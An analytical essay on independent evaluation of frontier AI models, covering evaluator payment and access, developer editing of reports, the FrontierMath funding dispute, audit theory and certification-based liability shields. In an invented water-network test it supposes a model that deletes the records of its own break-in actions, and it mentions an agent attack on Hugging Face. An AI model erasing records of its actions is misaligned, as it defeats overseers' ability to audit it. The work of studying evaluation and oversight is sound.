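Evaluators who test a model shortly before its release often have less time and less control over the wording of their findings. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

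OpenAI had more control over METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Lawyers might reasonably check for leaked secrets, but communications staff also protect the company's reputation, and an evaluator that expects them to read its draft may soften its wording before anyone asks. Readers would need the earlier drafts to find out whether this happened.

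Lack of time can weaken an evaluation more than editing does. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR received no fee that could have biased this result, but the result was still weak.

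The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw in the model's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version to verify the fix. This is the clearest example here of restricted access limiting an evaluator that is financially independent of the developer.

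### Gray Swan's public ranking

Gray Swan's arrangement is the opposite of METR's. It sells safety testing to developers, but anyone who pays for ordinary access to a released model can test it without the developer's permission. Gray Swan also publishes a ranking of several developers' models based on its own safety tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Gray Swan's testing for earlier models. If their models rank well, the ranking alone can't show whether Gray Swan favours its customers or the models behave better, perhaps partly because Gray Swan found flaws earlier.

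Other researchers could check for favouritism by running similar scenarios on the same models, but they couldn't easily do this for METR's work inside Anthropic. On some questions, a paid evaluator whose results others can repeat may therefore deserve more trust than an unpaid one whose evidence is secret. However, a ranking of released models doesn't cover unreleased ones.

### The FrontierMath dispute

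A developer that pays for a test sometimes gains control over it. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

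Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI apologised for not being more open and said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it broke this promise. In April 2025, Epoch AI found that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. That version was different from the one in OpenAI's announcement and used less computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

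FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but similar terms would be worse in a safety evaluation, because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to refuse exactly the requests on the test. The payment for FrontierMath mattered mainly because it came with access to the answers and a promise of secrecy, and a contract could have provided the same money without either.

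Evaluators can also use technical means to hide their questions from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers describing a method under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. It would stop the developer from preparing for particular questions, but the developer would still choose which model to provide.

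### Evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have started to write rules for these negotiations. Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has negotiated "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work even when it can't publish the underlying evidence.

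These rights make it harder for a developer to pass off a narrow assessment as a thorough one. They also place little burden on the developer, because an evaluator can reveal that it asked for something and didn't get it without exposing any secrets. But readers can't judge how worried to be from a bare statement that redactions affected a conclusion. METR (2026) went further in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It had read the unredacted report, and it assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

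Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI over access or redactions to the company's executives, and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Most commercial contracts would give an outside evaluator less recourse. But everyone who can overrule OpenAI's staff in this process belongs to OpenAI or the Foundation. A dispute panel that included someone chosen by the evaluators would be more convincing.

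### Separating payment from control

None of these cases has a comparison group. METR did not repeat its Anthropic assessment for a fee, and nobody knows what Accenture would have concluded from the same evidence. Developers also choose whom to invite, and organisations that refuse fees probably differ in other ways from those that accept them. The cases can show that a developer had the power to limit a finding, and sometimes that it used this power, but not how often such power changes findings or whether payment would have changed them more.

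Better disclosure could answer part of this fairly soon. Before sending a draft to the developer, an evaluator could deposit a copy with a trusted outsider, such as a government institute, with a severity rating for each finding. After publication, the outsider could count how many findings had disappeared or become milder. Each report would be compared only with its own draft, so there would be no need to compare evaluators. This method would miss any softening that happened before the first draft.

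To study access and payment, researchers would need a public list of every engagement, including those that either side abandoned. The list would have to record fees, free computing, the time allowed and each access request the developer refused. If it left out abandoned engagements, it would miss the evaluators who walked away because the terms were too restrictive, and the terms developers offer would seem less restrictive than they are.

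An experiment would give a clearer answer. Suppose researchers hid 20 flaws in a test model and gave it to four evaluation teams, who didn't know how many there were. The developer would choose and pay two of the teams, while a foundation would pay the other two. In each pair, one team would get ordinary access and the other would get deep access. The results might look like this:

| | Ordinary access | Deep access |
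|---|---|---|
| Foundation pays | 6 flaws reported | 14 flaws reported |
| Developer chooses and pays | 5 flaws reported | 11 flaws reported |

In this invented example, deep access raises the number of reported flaws by six to eight, while payment by the developer lowers it by one to three. But one team may be better than another, so the teams would have to swap conditions and repeat the exercise on several models. The paying developer would also need a real reason to want a clean report, such as a planned release that depended on it. Otherwise the paid teams would feel no pressure to please the developer, and the experiment would understate the effect of payment.

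## Whether payment changes what an evaluation means

Fees and restricted access can make an evaluator's report less accurate. Even an accurate report can be more useful to its buyer than to the public, because it answers the buyer's question and supports the buyer's decision. Payment might therefore change what an evaluation means even when all its numbers are correct.

### One test for three buyers

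Suppose an evaluator builds a copy of a water company's computer network and asks a model to break in and shut off the pumps. The model succeeds in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3%. The evaluator does the same work equally well for a developer, an insurer and a government. All the figures in this example are invented.

The developer wants to know whether it can release the model. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 5%, so 3% is a pass. Developers often want outside tests for this sort of confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise.

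The insurer wants to set a premium. If each percentage point adds $1 million to expected yearly claims, 3% adds about $3 million. The government wants to know whether the water supply is safe, so it may care most about how the model got in. If all 12 break-ins used the same faulty pump controller, officials would want water companies to replace it whatever happened to the model.

The three buyers would also stop testing at different points. After 400 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%. The developer has already passed, so it has little reason to pay for more attempts. The insurer's claims would differ by $3.5 million a year across that range, so it might buy another 1,200 attempts. If the observed rate stayed at 3%, the range would narrow to 2.3% to 4.0%. The government might stop the attempts and spend its remaining time on the controller.

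Suppose the evaluator notices that in one run the model deleted the records of what it had done. Nobody had asked the evaluator about this. Under a typical confidentiality agreement, an evaluator working for the developer would tell only the developer.

| | Developer buys the test | Insurer commissions it | Government orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the rate below 5%? | What will claims cost? | Is the water supply safe? |
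| Testing stops when | The model has clearly passed or failed | More testing would cost more than it saves | Officials know what to fix, or time runs out |
| Who hears about the deleted records | Developer | Insurer | Officials, who can warn other agencies |
| Use of the report | Release the model, reassure customers | Set the premium and conditions | Restrict the model, protect water companies |

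Most of these differences depend on who orders the test. Payment matters mainly because the payer usually gives the instructions, but the two roles can be separated. A government could order a test and bill the developer, much as the US Food and Drug Administration charges companies for its drug reviews. A charity could pay for a test of a question the developer chose.

### Does it matter who paid if the evidence is open?

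If the evaluator publishes its methods, the exact model version and a record of all 400 attempts, anyone can check the 3% figure, so who paid makes little difference to how far the figure itself can be trusted.

However, readers also need to know how the evaluator decided when to stop. Suppose the model's true success rate is 6%, above the 5% limit, so it should fail. If the evaluator has to make all 400 attempts, the model has about a 17% chance of scoring below 5% by luck. If the developer can end the test at 100 attempts if the rate so far is below 5%, the chance of a pass rises to about 35%. In both cases every attempt is genuine and every record is public. Evaluators could solve this by publishing a plan before they start, as medical researchers do when they register a clinical trial.

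Open data also can't show what a different question would have revealed. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drug and device trials and found that trials with industry sponsors were 27% more likely to report favourable results. But on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored trials were no worse. Some of the gap may come from the choice of question. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. Likewise, a developer could test its model's ability to attack a well-defended water company when most real ones have poor defences.

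Checking open evidence can also be expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If METR and OpenAI published all the underlying records, another team could repeat the analysis with a different company's model, but it might need a similar sum, so most readers would still have to trust somebody else's analysis.

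### Power's account of auditing as ritual

A less trusting view is that a paid report is a product, and its buyer wants reassurance. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) is the best-known account of how audits can become rituals. Power, an accounting professor, studied the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to places such as hospitals and universities, and argued that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. Auditors can't watch every operation in a hospital, so they check whether the hospital has a system for checking itself. Staff then spend time producing the records that auditors want. The audit gives everyone some comfort, even if it reveals little about patients' care.

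Something similar could happen to the water-company test. The developer might announce that outsiders had tested its model for cyberattacks, and few customers would read further. The White House accord also looks rather like one of Power's examples, because its auditors are due before its standards.

An evaluation is a ritual if a bad result would have changed nothing. If the developer would have released the model on the same day even had it broken in 100 times out of 400, the test had no effect on the release. The test also had no effect on an insurer that would have charged the same premium, or on a government that would still have done nothing.

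So Power's argument is only partly about payment. Many of the audits that worried him were ones governments demanded of public services, and a government could order the water-company test mainly to calm voters. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that an audit matters either. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The law leaves employers a lot of discretion over whether it covers them.

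Other scholars have disputed Power's thesis, including Maltby (2007) in *There is no such thing as an audit society*. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses the criticism that the original book lacked a mechanism to explain how these effects persist, and offers one based on how organisations build up audit trails. The record in frontier AI doesn't fit the pessimistic view very well, because some evaluations have affected what companies do or what the public knows. Developers have fixed flaws that the UK and US institutes found, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic's account of its research speed.

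### Can payment weaken a sense of duty?

A third view is that people who would do something because it is right may stop seeing it as a duty once money is involved. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the social scientist Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where people gave blood without pay, with the United States, where blood banks paid many donors. He argued that payment discouraged altruism and made blood less safe, because people who needed the money had a reason to hide their illnesses. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked why letting some people sell blood should make others less willing to give it. Titmuss's comparison couldn't settle the matter, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

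*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on this question. It tracked how many parents arrived late to collect their children at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3) per child when a parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. The number of late parents roughly doubled at the six centres. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

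Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, call this explanation "intuitively powerful". Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss another possibility: parents may have worried about some unknown penalty for lateness, such as losing their child's place, until the fine showed them that the worst outcome was a small charge.

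Later evidence points both ways:

- Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered people in Sweden about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but it recovered to 53% when they could give the money to charity. There was no significant effect among men.
- Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards had a larger effect. The share of donors who were ineligible to give blood did not rise. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a drive nearby.
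- In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) asked students 50 quiz questions. Unpaid students answered about 28 correctly. Those who earned a tiny sum for each correct answer managed only about 23, but those who earned ten times as much got about 34.
- A French city that began fining parents for late collection had the opposite experience to Haifa. It had involved parents in the design, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and made the fine depend on the length of the delay and the parents' income.

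Small payments can clearly backfire, but larger ones usually work, and much depends on how people understand the payment.

None of this evidence applies closely to AI evaluators. Blood donors in these studies moved from giving something to selling it, whereas an evaluator's staff earn a salary whether the money comes from a developer, an insurer or a government. The closest evidence on salaries is from Mexico, where Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly varied the pay offered for government jobs. Higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less motivated by public service, though the jobs were for community development workers, not technical experts. The Gujarat reforms also made pollution auditors more honest while nearly doubling their fee, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money itself corrupts professional judgement.

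The theory is more plausible for two smaller groups. Some people accept lower pay at a nonprofit evaluator because they see the work as a public service, and they might leave or work less hard if the nonprofit became an ordinary contractor. Others find flaws in AI models in their spare time and report them without pay. A token reward of $20 could discourage them, although a large one would probably attract more reports.

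The day-care experiment may apply more to developers than to evaluators, because the parents were the ones paying. A developer that has bought an audit may feel it has done its duty and worry less about dangers the auditor didn't check for. A small fine, such as the one in Illinois, could have a similar effect if a very large company treated it as the price of breaking its own safety framework.

Researchers could test whether the source of payment affects evaluators by giving several teams the same records, in which they have hidden some odd behaviour outside the assigned question. They would tell some teams that a developer was paying and others that a foundation was, then count how many teams in each group investigated the odd behaviour. This would measure effort beyond the contract, where a sense of duty should make the most difference.

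### Public duties for privately paid auditors

Accounting law shows that a private client can pay for work that legally belongs partly to the public. In the 1970s, the US tax authority started a criminal investigation of the oil company Amerada Hess after finding a questionable payment of $7,830. It demanded papers from the company's auditor, Arthur Young, including the auditor's estimates of how much more tax Amerada might owe if officials challenged its returns. An appeals court held that the estimates were confidential, as a lawyer's notes would be.

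The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). The Court reasoned that a lawyer is the client's adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies a company's public accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". It called this a "public watchdog" function and said the auditor owed ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. Although Amerada had chosen and paid Arthur Young, that did not entitle it to keep the papers secret.

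If the same rule applied to the water-company test, a regulator could demand the evaluator's notes on all 12 break-ins and on the deleted records, even though the developer had paid for those notes. This would be a considerable change for evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

But an auditor's legal duty is narrower than the word "watchdog" suggests. Investors who lost money in the computer maker Osborne sued Arthur Young over a careless audit. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the Supreme Court of California held that an auditor owes no general duty of care to people who are not its clients. The judges worried that auditors would otherwise face huge claims from strangers. As a result, investors in California who relied on an audit often could not sue if the auditor had merely been careless.

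More specific laws do more to protect the public. Under a 1995 US law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a public company must report it to the board if managers do not deal with it. If the board does not tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day, the auditor must. The Illinois audit provisions have no equivalent. A rule like the 1995 one could require the evaluator in the example to warn a named agency about the pump controller, no matter who ordered the test.

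A law can also set when testing stops. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that short tests and static benchmarks reveal little about how AI performs in the real world, and that governments should build on continuing evaluation with a basis in law. A developer that had to repeat the water-company test every three months could not stop after passing once. Professional codes can impose public duties too, but unless a law prevents it, a developer can hire someone who has not signed the code.

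### When a certificate limits liability

Evaluations often become evidence in lawsuits. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards*, a US government document on AI accountability, notes that such information can make it easier to bring a case, and that developers can also benefit from knowing which processes they could defend in court.

Suppose criminals use the model to shut off a town's water, and the town sues the developer. Under ordinary liability, the town's lawyers could cite the 12 break-ins as evidence that the developer knew its model was dangerous. Now suppose the developer has a certificate, because 3% is below the certifier's limit of 5%, and the law presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care. The developer's lawyers would cite the same test in its defence, and the town would have to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate.

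In California, the May 2025 version of SB 813 would have created this presumption for developers certified by a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes that version as a voluntary framework and lists no legal protection among its main provisions. The state has until January 2028 to certify its first independent verification organisations, according to Stan.

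During the bill's passage, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* defined these organisations as auditors able to assess whether AI systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements". A certificate that a system does so would be closer to a mark of quality. Customers could ignore it if they thought the test was weak, but a court applying the 2025 presumption would have had to give it weight.

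Legal protection encourages developers to get certified, but it also affects what both sides want from the report. The developer needs a clear statement that it met the standard. The deleted records don't help with this and could help a claimant, so the developer's lawyers might ask the evaluator to mention them only in a separate, private letter. The evaluator might agree without thinking it had hidden anything, since the standard only covers break-ins.

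CDT's criteria for third-party assessment concern what happens after a test. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Bogen would add standards for measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, an obligation to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. The table applies these criteria to the water-company test.

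| What CDT's Bogen asks for | What it would mean for a certificate that limits liability |
|---|---|
| Measurement standards | Someone other than the developer sets the 5% limit and the number of attempts |
| A channel for failed checks | Water companies and officials hear about the pump controller |
| Mandatory fixes | The developer loses the certificate if it does not deal with the deleted records by a set date |
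| Clear responsibilities | The law states who answers for the harm if the developer is protected and the evaluator made a mistake |

CDT (2025) argued that testing a system against defined standards can be a compelling way to bring about specific actions, such as required repairs or a decision on whether the product may be sold. A certificate with legal force would be a strong example. It would also make mistakes in the standard more serious, because a limit that was too lenient would both mislead customers and weaken victims' claims.

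*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes two other CDT worries that a liability shield would make worse. CDT worries that assessment could become a "regulatory moat" that protects large companies from smaller rivals. If certification costs $1 million, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.2% of it on legal protection, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 20% or go without. CDT also worries that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

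Legislators could deal with the second problem by limiting the protection to the harms tested. A developer that passed the water-company test might then have some defence if criminals used its model to attack a water company, but none if the model gave a landlord biased advice about which tenants to reject.
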